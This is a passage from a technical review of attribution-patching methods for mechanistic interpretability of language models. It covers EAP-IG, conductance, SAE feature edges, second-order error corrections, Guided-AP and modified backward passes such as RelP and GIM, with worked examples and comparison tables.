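Here $z_u$ is the output of u, $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss at the input of v, and the loss L is the negative of the metric. The points $t_k$ run from 0 to 1 − 1/N. The first factor is the same full difference as in ordinary edge attribution patching, so EAP-IG changes only the gradient.

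With five steps, the method takes five runs plus one forward pass on the corrupted prompt. The clean activations come from the run at t = 0. The total is equivalent to about 16 forward passes, compared with about four for ordinary edge attribution patching. The computation times Zhang and colleagues measured on IOI differ by almost the same factor.

#### Why the scores stop adding up

The embeddings move in a straight line, so completeness holds for them, meaning that the scores of all the edges leaving the embeddings add up to the difference in loss between the clean and corrupted prompts, apart from numerical error. Completeness does not hold deeper in the model, because hidden activations do not move in a straight line when the embeddings do.

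Suppose an embedding has a single coordinate e that goes from 0 to 1, a hidden neuron computes h = e², and the metric is m = h². The metric rises from 0 to 1, and all of that change passes through h, so the exact effect of patching h is 1. Interpolating the embedding sets e = t, with t going from 0 to 1, so h = t². The slope of the metric with respect to h is then 2h = 2t², which averages 2/3 over the path. Multiplying this average by the neuron's activation difference of 1 gives a score of 2/3, which is less than the exact effect.

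The score is too low because h lags behind e. At t = 0.5, the neuron has covered only a quarter of its range. It changes slowly at first, where the metric is flat, and quickly near the end, where the metric is steep. A plain average over t weights all the gradients equally, but the correct total weights each gradient by how much the neuron changes at that point. EAP-GP has the same mismatch because it also multiplies an average gradient from a curved path by the overall difference.

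#### Following the actual movement

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define a score that uses the correct weights. They call it conductance. In the notation used here, the conductance of a neuron h is

$$\int_0^1 \nabla_h m \cdot \frac{dh}{dt}\, dt$$

In the example, dh/dt is 2t, so the integrand is 2t² × 2t = 4t³ and the integral is 1. The conductances of all the neurons in a layer add up to the total change in the output if every path from input to output passes through that layer. Computing conductance takes hardly any more passes than running EAP-IG. The researcher stores each node's value at every point and multiplies each gradient by the change in value from one point to the next.

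Conductance restores completeness, but it doesn't estimate the indirect effect either. Suppose neuron A responds only to blends of the two tokens, with value 4t(1 − t), which is 0 at both ends and 1 halfway. Neuron B rises steadily from 0 to 1, and the metric is their product, AB.

| Method | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching, one neuron at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IG, both neurons along a straight line | 0 | 0 | 0 |
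| EAP-IG's averaging rule | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Conductance | −2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

The metric is 0 on both the clean and corrupted prompts, and patching either neuron leaves it at 0. EAP-IG's rule still gives B a positive score because of an interaction that occurs only on blended embeddings. Conductance offsets that score by giving A a negative one, even though A has the same value on both prompts. Interpolating both neurons' values directly along a straight line avoids the problem because A stays at 0.

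Interpolating the whole input strengthens the earlier objection to using values that the model never produces. When only one node is interpolated, odd behaviour at the blended values cancels out, but interpolating the embeddings makes every hidden node react to inputs that match no text, and those reactions affect the other nodes' gradients. EAP-IG is therefore best understood as a way of ranking edges, and Hanna and colleagues defend it mainly by the circuits it finds.

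### Comparing the variants on the same tasks

Hanna and colleagues tested several versions of the method on six tasks in GPT-2 small, judging each by the faithfulness of the resulting circuits. Interpolating the embeddings worked about as well as interpolating the outputs of one sublayer at a time. The second procedure needs 25 times as many runs in this model, but for heads and MLPs the extra compute improved faithfulness little or not at all.

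Their adaptation of the sublayer method sets the output of the sending node u to blends of its clean and corrupted values and averages the gradient at the input of the receiving node v over those blends. Marks and colleagues average gradients this way for nodes, but their formula for edges uses only gradients at the clean values. The comparison therefore tests the choice of path, not the edge scores in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. The prose accompanying the adapted formula describes blending the values of v instead of u, so a reimplementation should follow the formula.

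Hanna and colleagues also tested a variant from the code of AutoCircuit, a circuit-finding library by Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024). This variant blends the outputs of all the nodes in a single run, so it needs N runs, like EAP-IG. It blends each node's corrupted output with the output the node computes during that run, rather than with its stored clean output. EAP-IG gave more faithful circuits than this variant on every task except IOI.

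The variant's definition suggests a reason. In a chain of linear nodes where each reads only the one before it, setting t = 0.5 makes the first node's output half clean and half corrupted. The second node therefore computes a value that is already half corrupted, and blending it again leaves only a quarter of the clean value. By the fifth node, about 3% is left. The residual stream makes this effect weaker in a real model, but later nodes will still tend to be closer to their corrupted values than t indicates. The gradients shrink too, because each blend passes back only half of the gradient through the node's own calculation.

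Averaging the gradients from only the clean and corrupted runs did nearly as well as EAP-IG, which suggests that the exact path matters little for selecting edges in this model.

### What changes when the nodes are SAE features

If the experimenter moves every SAE coefficient and the error term from clean to corrupted together, the activation vector x moves too:

$$\sum_i f_i(t)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(t) = x_{\text{clean}} + t\,(x_{\text{corr}} - x_{\text{clean}})$$

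The joint path in feature space is therefore the same as a straight line between the two activation vectors. Write $\bar{g}$ for the average gradient of m along that line. The score of feature i is

$$(f_{i,\text{corr}} - f_{i,\text{clean}})\; v_i^{\top} \bar{g}$$

and the score of the error term is its own change multiplied by $\bar{g}$. A researcher can compute $\bar{g}$ once, without running the SAE inside the model, and then score the features of any SAE trained on the same activation.

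Marks and colleagues mention this shortcut for computing gradients, but they insert the SAE's decomposition into the model's calculation instead, so they need the special handling of the error term described earlier. The two approaches give the same result by the chain rule.

This result requires moving the error term along with the features. If the error term stayed at its clean value, the path would end at a vector that belongs to neither input, and the scores would add up to the effect of patching in that vector. Including the error term also shows how much of the effect the SAE fails to explain. Marks and colleagues noticed that error terms accounted for a smaller proportion of the total effect in circuits from qualitatively better SAEs, and they suggest developing this into a measure of SAE quality.

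#### Features that are active on only one input

A "plural subject" feature may have a coefficient of 0 on "The teacher" and 5 on "The teachers". It still has a nonzero gradient on the clean run, because raising the coefficient above 0 would change the model's output. Both AtP and IG can therefore give it a nonzero score.

Along the straight path, this feature's coefficient rises steadily and reaches 2.5 at t = 0.5. The SAE's encoder would give a different value for the blended activation, because it computes a score for each feature and then applies a ReLU, which turns negative scores into coefficients of 0. Suppose the score is −5 on the clean input and +5 on the corrupted input. The score reaches 0 at the midpoint of the path, so the encoder would keep the coefficient at 0 until then and raise it to 5 over the second half.

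The difference affects which node gets the credit. Suppose the metric has a slope of 1 along the feature's direction during the first half of the path and 0 during the second. The straight path gives the feature 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. Following the encoder's coefficients instead, as conductance would, gives the feature 0, because its coefficient doesn't start to rise until the metric has gone flat, and the error term gets the 2.5. The sum over all features and the error term is the same either way.

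#### Grouping token positions

Each feature also appears at every token position, so researchers must decide whether to count those copies as one node or many. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) faced this choice in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, when they adapted the method to Gemma-1 2B, which has about 30 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. Their prompts list examples of a task, such as "hot → cold, big → small", and the model must work out the task and complete the next pair.

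They sort tokens into six types, including input words, arrows and output words, and combine a feature's effects over all tokens of one type. The same feature can then appear in the circuit once for arrows and once for output words, which separates roles that a sum over the whole prompt would merge. Corresponding words also don't have to be at the same position in every prompt. Scores from AtP or from joint interpolation within a layer suit this grouping because they divide up a single total, whereas exact effects measured one position at a time can count the same interaction more than once.

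They also had to change the metric. When they measured only the last pair in the list, features relevant to the task often had strongly negative effects on the other pairs. They suspected that gradients faded on the way back to the earlier pairs, or that features for copying repeated text dominated the prediction of the last pair. So they used the predictions for every pair except the first.

### Scoring the connections between features

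In EAP-IG, the output of a head or MLP reaches the input of a later node unchanged, because the residual stream only adds outputs together. Connections between SAE features are less direct. A change in one feature passes through part of the model and then through another SAE's encoder before it alters a feature in the next layer. Marks and colleagues therefore include a factor for how strongly the downstream feature d responds to the upstream feature u:

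$$\widehat{\text{IE}}(u \to d) = \nabla_d m \,\big|_{d_{\text{clean}}}\; \nabla_u d \,\big|_{u_{\text{clean}}}\; (u_{\text{corr}} - u_{\text{clean}})$$

If u rises by 5, each unit of u raises d by 0.2, and each unit of d raises m by 0.3, then the edge score is 5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.3.

In the corresponding exact experiment, the experimenter patches u on the clean run and records the resulting value of d. On a fresh clean run, the experimenter then sets only d to that value and measures the change in m. The expression in the paper's appendix gives the value of m after the intervention but doesn't subtract its clean value, which is necessary because the score estimates a change.

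Both gradients come from the clean run, with no averaging. Edge scores are therefore products of local slopes, like AtP scores, even in circuits whose node scores come from integrated gradients. A node can pass the threshold because of gradients taken far from its clean value, while its edge scores still depend on slopes at the clean value. In the Pythia-70M circuit for agreement across a relative clause, Marks and colleagues kept nodes with scores above 0.1 in absolute value and edges above 0.01.

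#### Removing indirect routes

The formula above applies to connections between the residual stream and the attention or MLP output next to it. A connection from one residual layer to the next needs a correction, because part of the influence travels through the attention and MLP features in between, which have edges of their own. Marks and colleagues subtract these routes:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}(u \to d) = \nabla_d m \left( \nabla_u d - \sum_{q} \nabla_q d\; \nabla_u q \right) (u_{\text{corr}} - u_{\text{clean}})$$

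The sum runs over the intermediate nodes q, and every gradient is again taken at the clean values. If each unit of u raises d by 0.9 in total, and 0.4 of that passes through an MLP feature, the direct response is 0.5. With the other numbers from the first example, the edge's score is 5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.75. Without the subtraction it would be 1.35, and the effect through the MLP feature would be counted twice.

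An error term in Pythia-70M has 512 coordinates, so computing these products naively would take 512 backward passes, one to find how each coordinate responds to u. Marks and colleagues instead compute the gradient of m at the error term and hold it constant. They then multiply the error term by that gradient to get a single number, and differentiate that number with respect to u. This gives the same product in two backward passes.

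#### Edges into inactive features

Using clean gradients misses every edge into a ReLU feature that is inactive on the clean input. The feature's encoder score is below zero, so a small change upstream leaves its coefficient at 0, and the response $\nabla_u d$ is zero for every upstream feature u. The "plural subject" feature can have a large node score on the teacher pair and still have no incoming edges.

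Swapping the labels restores those edges and removes the edges into features active only on "The teacher". Averaging over a dataset with both kinds of pair recovers some edges of both kinds, but at reduced strength because half the pairs contribute zero. Averaging the gradients along the path would also help, since it would include points where the feature is active.

### When a small change selects different features

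This problem is more serious for top-k SAEs. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) studied public SAEs on Pythia models, including several that keep only 16 of 32,768 features at each token position. Li changed one feature's coefficient in one layer and recorded the next layer's SAE coefficients.

Across five pairs of top-k SAEs, setting the upstream feature to zero changed which features the next SAE selected in 74% to 89% of cases. Reducing its coefficient by 10% changed the selection in 19% to 25% of cases. When setting the feature to zero changed the selection, the features that entered or left accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in coefficients. A derivative taken before the intervention omits these entries and exits because it holds the original selection fixed.

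The share is large because a newly selected feature jumps from 0 to a value near the cutoff, even if its score has moved only slightly. At the median, the coefficients of entering and leaving features moved between 5.7 and 10.1 times as far as their encoder scores. For comparison, Li tested a pair of SAEs with a ReLU, which has no jump at zero. Setting an upstream feature to zero switched at least one downstream feature on or off in 69% of cases, but the features that switched accounted for only 5% of the change.

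The ReLU figure doesn't rule out large errors in the edge scores, because Li removed one feature at a time, which usually changes the next layer only slightly. Replacing a singular subject with a plural one can take a downstream feature from 0 to a large value, and an edge score based on the clean gradient will miss all of that change.

Li's repair uses the derivatives to predict the new encoder score of every feature, selected or not, and then applies the top-k rule again. For Pythia-70M at layers 3 and 4, this reduced the median error in the predicted coefficient change from 0.739 to 0.121 times the size of the true change. Li found that selecting again also lowered the error of integrated gradients, which averages derivatives along the intervention. This is expected, because an average of slopes leaves out a jump. The repair has little practical advantage so far, because running the model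 again was faster at the numbers of interventions Li timed.

Better predictions of the coefficients did not give better predictions of the model's output. On subject-verb agreement, Li wrote the predicted coefficients back into the model and compared the predicted change in its preference between verb forms with the true change. Reselecting features was less accurate than keeping the original selection. Decoding the features that enter and leave changes the activation more than the model itself does. The SAE's error term offsets these jumps when it stays in the calculation, but nothing offsets them when the coefficients are written back alone. Li tested this on one task and one pair of SAEs. Keeping the selection fixed may therefore do little harm to node scores, which measure effects on the output, but it will leave most of the changes out of a map of which features activate which others.

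## How large the error is, and how to detect and correct it

AtP follows the tangent to the metric curve g at the clean value, so its error is the gap between the tangent and the curve at t = 1. Zhang and Wang estimate this gap from the next term of the Taylor series, ½g″(0). For a single neuron, g″(0) is δ² times the second derivative of m. For a vector, the second derivatives form a matrix H, called the Hessian. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along coordinate i changes as coordinate j moves. The error is then

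$$\text{IE} - \text{AtP} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \Phi$$

where H is taken at the clean value and Φ contains everything beyond second order.

In the earlier example, a head's output changes by 0.3 in one coordinate and −0.1 in another, with slopes of 2 and 4, so AtP gives 0.2. If H has 2 and 4 on its diagonal and 1 off the diagonal, then δᵀHδ is 2(0.09) + 4(0.01) + 2(−0.03) = 0.16, and adding half of it raises the estimate to 0.28. On the concave curve g(t) = g(0) + 0.8t − 0.4t², half the second derivative is −0.4, which is the whole error because the curve has no higher-order terms.

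### A bound on the remainder

To limit Φ, Zhang and Wang assume that m is twice continuously differentiable near the path from the clean to the corrupted value, and that H doesn't change too fast along it:

$$\lVert H(a(t)) - H(a(0)) \rVert \le L\, t\, \lVert \delta \rVert$$

L is a constant that may differ from node to node. The remainder is an integral of the change in H,

$$\Phi = \int_0^1 (1-t)\; \delta^{\top} \left[ H(a(t)) - H(a(0)) \right] \delta \; dt$$

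and putting the assumption into it gives

$$|\Phi| \le L \lVert\delta\rVert^3 \int_0^1 t(1-t)\, dt = \frac{L \lVert \delta \rVert^3}{6}$$

Softmax and the smooth activation functions in most language models meet the condition, and so does normalisation unless the vector it rescales has almost no variance. ReLU does not, because its slope changes abruptly at zero. In the earlier network 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the first and second derivatives are both zero at x = 2, so the second-order term can't correct AtP's error there.

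Zhang and Wang tested the bound on attention heads, estimating L from how H's action on δ differed between t = 0, 0.5 and 1. The bound held for 82% of head-prompt pairs in GPT-2 small and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. It cannot fail with the true L, so the failures mean that H changed faster between the three points than the estimated L allowed, or that rounding interfered. Most of the failures in GPT-2 small were in the first layer. The bound was also loose, with a median of 3.4 times the actual remainder in GPT-2 small and 7.6 times in Gemma-2-2B. Estimating L for one node takes more compute than patching the node exactly, so the bound is useful for explaining when AtP works but not as a practical guarantee.

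### When the linear estimate is reliable

The formula gives three conditions for a small relative error.

AtP is more accurate when the activation difference δ is small. Doubling δ doubles the AtP estimate but quadruples the second-order term, so the relative error roughly doubles. When Zhang and Wang used AtP to score SAE features in two layers of GPT-2 small on IOI, its correlation with exact patching was at least 0.9996 over about 2,500 features per layer. The correlation was probably this high because each feature accounts for only a small part of the change in the activation vector.

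The metric should also have little curvature along δ. Large entries in H don't matter if they correspond to directions in which the node's activation doesn't change, or if their contributions cancel.

Finally, the first-order term should not be close to zero. If it is, as when effects along different paths nearly cancel, even slight curvature can make the relative error large, although the absolute error may be tiny.

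The conditions hold more often for some kinds of node than for others. The table gives median relative errors for Pythia-410M on factual prompts in which a random token replaces one of the original tokens.

| Node | AtP | AtP plus the second-order term |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head output | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Neuron, before its activation function | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Neuron, after its activation function | 4.3% | 4.0% |
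| Whole residual vector | 45.4% | 13.6% |

The large error for the residual stream agrees with Nanda's early check. For neurons patched after the activation function, the error is small, and the second-order term removes almost none of it.

### A score for untrustworthy estimates

A researcher who could compare every estimate with its exact effect would not need the estimate. Zhang and Wang propose a score that uses only the clean run and δ:

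$$R = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\text{AtP}|}$$

The numerator can be computed without forming the full matrix H, which would be enormous for a residual vector. The software computes the gradient of m at the node and keeps a record of the calculation so that it can differentiate the gradient too. It then takes the dot product of the gradient with δ, and a second backward pass from the result gives the Hessian-vector product Hδ. Taking the dot product of Hδ with δ gives δᵀHδ. On Pythia-410M, this took 2.8 times as long as AtP.

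In the example with the head, R is 0.08/0.2 = 0.4. If the remainder is small, R is close to the size of the error divided by the size of the estimate, rather than by the size of the true effect. On the concave curve, AtP gives 0.8 and the true effect is 0.4, so R is 0.5 even though the estimate is 100% too large.

When the remainder is not small, R can correctly flag an unreliable estimate but measure its error poorly. In the sigmoid example, where a neuron falls from 6 to 0, R is about 3, which is high enough to flag the estimate, but the actual error is 33 times the estimate.

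Zhang and Wang tested whether the score could identify bad estimates, defined as those with a relative error above 50%, among 3,600 nodes (heads and neurons) in Pythia-410M. The AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen bad estimate has a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, was 0.70. Guessing would give 0.5. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the nodes, including 89% of the bad estimates (the recall), but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad (the precision).

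These percentages imply that about 16% of all the estimates were bad, and about 3% of the unflagged ones. The score is therefore more reliable when it leaves a node unflagged than when it flags one. The AUC is hard to reconcile with the recall and precision. With the same recall and precision, a score that ordered nodes at random within the flagged and unflagged groups would have a higher AUC, about 0.79. Either the score ranks nodes within those groups worse than chance, or the figures don't describe the same set of nodes. The figures are also in doubt because, in an appendix, the same threshold flags only 7% of components in Pythia-410M, and Zhang and Wang don't explain the difference.

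Most of the mistakes involve nodes that matter little. When Zhang and Wang left out the quarter of nodes with the smallest δ, or the quarter with the smallest true effects, the AUC was above 0.97 in every model they evaluated.

They recommend scoring every node with AtP, flagging those with a high R, and applying the second-order correction only to the flagged nodes. On IOI in GPT-2 small, they report that this gives 97% of the benefit of correcting every node with 28% of the compute. But R and the correction are both built from ½δᵀHδ, so once a researcher has computed R for every node, correcting each one takes only one more addition. The workflow can save compute only if the flagged nodes get a treatment that needs more computation, such as a correction in several steps or an exact patch.

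### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang's main explanation is that the error arises downstream of the patched node rather than in the node itself. For neurons patched before the activation function f, they compared the metric's second derivative with f″. The metric's second derivative was 2 to 66 times larger across three model families, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting AtP with f″ alone gave errors above 750%, far worse than no correction.

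This comparison doesn't separate the two sources. If z is the neuron's input and a = f(z) is its output, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2 m}{dz^2} = \frac{dm}{da}\, f''(z) + \frac{d^2 m}{da^2}\, f'(z)^2$$

The first term comes from the neuron's own activation function and the second from the network after it. Using f″ alone leaves out the factor dm/da, which varies greatly from neuron to neuron and can have either sign. This omission would cause a low correlation and a bad correction even if the second term were zero.

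An exact patch gives the same result before and after a neuron's activation function, so any difference in AtP's error between the two positions must come from the function itself. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35.4% before the function and 6.2% after it. Most of the error at the earlier position therefore came from the activation function, which supports the choice by Kramár and colleagues to patch neurons after it.

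The explanation is right for attention heads because a head's output passes through a linear map into the residual stream, so all the nonlinearity comes after that map. In GPT-2 small, the estimate of L for a typical head fell from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last, as expected if curvature builds up over the remaining layers. The estimate did not decline this way in Gemma-2-2B.

### Correcting the estimate

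Adding ½δᵀHδ to the AtP score leaves only the remainder Φ as error. Zhang and Wang give the example of head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small on IOI. Its exact effect is 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads, but AtP scores it 0.174 and ranks it 27th. The correction raises the score to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's R is 1.32, so a threshold of 0.3 on R would have flagged it.

The correction recovered only 39% of the missing effect, and it can also overshoot. On IOI in Pythia-410M, it more than doubled the error. Zhang and Wang therefore divide the path into N steps and apply the correction at the start of each:

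$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} \left[ \frac{1}{N}\, \delta^{\top} \nabla_a m + \frac{1}{2N^2}\, \delta^{\top} H \delta \right]_{a = a((k-1)/N)}$$

The bound on the remainder shrinks to L‖δ‖³/(6N²).

The first part of this sum is IG with points that include the clean end of the path. The second part adds up to roughly (g′(1) − g′(0))/2N, which is the leading error of that choice of points. The multi-step correction thus uses second derivatives to correct IG's endpoint error, but better-placed points can correct it without them. In the sigmoid example, the exact effect is −0.498. The multi-step correction gives −0.059 with one step and −0.488 with five, while IG with five midpoints gives −0.498 with half as many backward passes as the five-step correction.

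Zhang and Wang compare the methods on the five heads with the largest exact effects, using the mean absolute error divided by the range of the exact effects. In this comparison, IG moves one head at a time. Ten steps of IG and five steps of the correction each take ten backward passes per head.

| Model and task | AtP | Correction, 1 step | Correction, 5 steps | IG, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
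| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% | 32.98% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% | 63.91% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |

Both IG and the five-step correction improve on AtP in every row, and they perform similarly. The five-step correction did significantly better than IG on two of the nine tasks, including IOI in GPT-2 small, and tied on the other seven. Zhang and Wang describe IG's ten points only as interpolation steps. If each point sits at one end of its part of the path, using midpoints instead might have changed the result on those two tasks.

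The table doesn't support their prediction that Pythia-410M on IOI would be the hard case for AtP, though it is the hard case for the one-step correction. AtP's error there is close to its error for GPT-2 small, and its error is much larger on factual recall in both models tested on that task.

#### Errors that should not be there

When one node moves, IG converges to the exact effect as the number of points grows. Zhang and Wang note this in an appendix and therefore treat IG as the limit of achievable accuracy. Yet its error on factual recall in Gemma-2-2B is 40.57%, which they don't explain.

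On IOI in Pythia-410M, IG's error rose from 17.26% with 10 steps to 18.47% with 35. If the error came from using too few points, the ordinary explanation, it should have fallen toward zero. On Gemma-2-2B, IG and the five-step correction agree to within 0.1 points, which suggests that both had converged to the same value and that the reference value was different.

The exact patches and the estimates may have corresponded to slightly different interventions, for instance because they changed different token positions. Rounding may also be the cause, since parts of the calculation ran at reduced precision. Both explanations are guesses. Until someone finds the cause, the 40% can't be treated as the error of IG, and the rows with high floors are weak evidence of how accurate any of these methods could be.

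#### Exact patching is often cheaper

Zhang and Wang recommend their correction especially for large models. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so ten steps of one-node IG take 10,240 backward passes per prompt. They put the total at about 25 GPU-days per task. The one-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours on models of this size.

Exact patching is the more relevant comparison. It has no error and takes roughly 20 GPU-hours, about a thirtieth of the compute of ten-step IG. The correction is worth using only if many nodes can share its backward passes.

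Zhang and Wang say that they can. The software computes a single Hessian-vector product for all the nodes' activation differences together, then takes each node's part of the result. That part includes the node's interactions with every other node, so it is not the node's own second-order term. In the earlier example of m = f₁f₂, with both features falling from 1 to 0, AtP correctly gives f₁ a score of −1. The shared product adds ½ for the interaction with f₂, which changes the score to −½, the score IG gives when both features move together.

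In a large model, a node's interactions with other nodes can be much larger than its own curvature. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, by Zhang, Wang and a third author, compared the two on IOI in Qwen3-8B. The combined size of a typical head's interactions was 5.8 times that of its own curvature among 32 heads, and 77 times among all 1,152. Computing a separate Hessian-vector product for each node avoids the interactions but gives up the time saved over exact patching. In the timings for Qwen3-8B, one such product took as long as about 15 exact patches run in batches.

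### Measuring a few nodes and correcting the rest

That comparison favours using the compute for exact patches and learning as much as possible from each one. An exact patch corrects one node's score and also measures AtP's error on that node. If other nodes have similar errors, the same measurement can improve their scores too. Guided-AP, the method proposed in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, uses this in two ways.

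#### On a single prompt

The first version scores the neurons of one layer on one prompt. Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 neurons per layer, and the method patches 256 of them exactly:

1. Rank the neurons by the size of their AtP scores and divide them into eight equal groups.
2. Patch eight neurons from each group, 64 in total, and take the median of AtP's errors.
3. Patch the 192 neurons with the largest AtP scores among those that remain.
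4. Add the median error to the score of every neuron that has not been patched.

The obvious alternative is to use the same running time to patch only the neurons with the largest scores. Compared with this method, Guided-AP's average error was 17% lower on IOI, 26% lower on factual recall and 20% lower on subject-verb agreement. Guided-AP had a lower error on at least 96 of 100 prompts for each task. In Qwen3-32B, the reductions were between 14% and 18%.

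The sample in step 2 has to be representative. When the researchers took the median error from the 256 largest scores instead, the average error nearly doubled on IOI and subject-verb agreement, because neurons with large scores have unusual errors.

The next table compares the methods on a smaller set of prompts. The error is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute effects, and times are in seconds per layer. The second-order correction and IG were applied only to the 256 neurons with the largest scores.

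| Method | IOI error | IOI time | Factual error | Factual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtP | 1.47% | 0.29 | 1.83% | 0.28 |
| Exact patches of the largest scores | 1.29% | 2.61 | 1.73% | 1.29 |
| Second-order correction, 1 step | 1.32% | 18.69 | 1.76% | 18.70 |
| One-node IG, 4 points | 1.31% | 73.76 | 1.76% | 73.31 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.69 | 1.23% | 1.30 |
| Exact patches of all neurons | 0 | 125.24 | 0 | 53.43 |

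On IOI, IG took about 28 times as long as running exact patches for the largest scores and was no more accurate. Its error was the same to three decimal places with eight points as with four. IG seems to have converged to roughly the right answer on this task, which makes it look even more likely that the 40% in Gemma-2-2B comes from a fault in the comparison.

The gains are real but modest, since AtP was already within 2% on this measure. They give almost no benefit to someone who only wants a list of important neurons. Adding one constant to all the unpatched scores can change their order only when they are ranked by absolute size, and both Guided-AP and the competing method found nearly all of the ten largest effects.

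Part of the shared error may also come from rounding. Every exact effect is a difference from the same clean run, so a rounding error in that run's metric shifts all of them equally. Recomputing the final logits at higher precision reduced the gain on IOI from 17% to about 10%.

#### Over many prompts

The second version uses the fact that AtP's error for a given head tends to be similar across prompts of one task. The researchers made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 calibration prompts, averaged AtP's error for each head, and added that average to the head's mean AtP score on 100 new prompts, without making any exact measurements on the new prompts.

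On factual recall, correcting AtP with measured effects lowered the error of the mean scores by 75% to 79% in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, although the calibration covered fewer than a fifth of the heads. Using the measured effects directly as the heads' averages was 6 to 15 times worse.

On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the correction raised the error by 52%. The paper suggests selection bias as the cause. On each calibration prompt, the researchers measured only the heads with the largest AtP scores, so the calibration data included a head only on prompts where its score was among the largest, and its errors there may not be typical. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice its size. On subject-verb agreement, the researchers found no reliable gain from the correction.

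Even where the correction helped, the paper projects that calibration would need roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts to overtake simple exact patching. Learning which heads to patch on each new prompt takes even longer to become worthwhile. Over 1,000 prompts, patching the heads with the largest scores did better in 108 of 120 comparisons and worse in none.

### Changing the backward pass

The corrections so far add to AtP. Relevance patching (RelP) and gradient interaction modifications (GIM) instead keep its three passes and change the rules the backward pass uses to compute the gradient.

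#### Relevance patching

Relevance patching, introduced by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, replaces some local slopes with ratios of output to input. For example, the GELU activation is GELU(x) = xΦ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Relevance patching treats Φ(x) as a constant, so the backward pass multiplies by Φ(x) instead of the true slope. Φ(x) is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the current point on the GELU curve, so it gives the exact change in output when x changes to zero.

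At x = −1, for example, GELU returns −0.159, so setting x to 0 raises the output by 0.159. The slope at −1 is −0.083, so AtP predicts a fall of 0.083, which is the wrong direction. Relevance patching correctly predicts a rise of 0.159. If the corrupted value isn't zero, the ratio used in relevance patching is only an approximation, but it may still be better than a slope taken where the curve is flat or bends.

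Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also froze the normalisation lengths and, in models whose MLPs multiply two signals together, halved the gradient to each factor. The wider set of rules also treats attention weights as constants, but they left that rule out, so the results below don't depend on it.

The table gives Pearson correlations with exact patching on IOI for four of the eight models.

| Model | Residual stream: AtP | RelP | Attention outputs: AtP | RelP | MLP outputs: AtP | RelP |
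|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.753 | 0.968 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.695 | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.501 | 0.948 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.391 | 0.769 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.910 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.230 | 0.549 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.471 | 0.622 |

Relevance patching helps most where AtP is weakest. For attention outputs the two methods are usually close, and AtP is slightly better in GPT-2 small. The lowest correlations are for Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the test, so the high values elsewhere may not carry over to larger models. All the nodes were whole-layer outputs or residual vectors, for which Kramár and colleagues recommend exact patching anyway. Correlation also doesn't measure errors of scale, since it would be the same if every score were twice as large as it should be.

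#### GIM and the effect of several nodes together

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) presents GIM, which is designed to estimate a different target, the effect of changing several interacting parts of the model together.

Their main example is a kind of backup inside a single attention head. Suppose the head attends equally to two tokens that carry the same information. Suppressing one attention score moves its weight to the other token, and the output hardly changes. The gradient shows the same thing. If $s_k$ is the attention weight on token k and $g_k$ is the gradient of m with respect to that weight, the gradient with respect to the score of token j is

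$$s_j \sum_{k \ne j} s_k (g_j - g_k)$$

The terms for tokens with the same information are zero because their g values are equal, and the other terms are small because their tokens have little weight. Edin and colleagues borrow a comparison from Pearl, in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment. Both shots matter, even though holding back either soldier alone wouldn't save him.

GIM makes three changes to the backward pass:

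- It recomputes the softmax at a temperature of 2, which halves the differences between scores and spreads the weights more evenly. With scores of 4, 4 and 0, the weight on the third token rises from 0.009 to 0.063, so the terms that compare it with the first two no longer almost disappear.
- It treats normalisation lengths as constants.
- It halves the gradient wherever two signals that depend on the same input multiply each other. If a query is 4x and a key is 5x, their product at x = 3 is 180. Setting x to zero removes 180, but the ordinary gradient multiplied by the change gives 360, because it counts the effect once through the query and once through the key.

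Edin and colleagues tested the first change by suppressing the two largest attention scores together in cases where this backup occurs. The new gradient matched the joint effect better than the ordinary gradient. They chose the method partly because it approximated joint effects well, so the agreement is less surprising than it would be if they had derived the rule in advance.

None of this guarantees accurate estimates for individual nodes. When two tokens are interchangeable, the exact effect of changing one score is small, and AtP correctly estimates it as small. The halving rule has a similar bias because a head that feeds only the query, and not the key, needs no halving. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that dividing by two is too coarse for single components.

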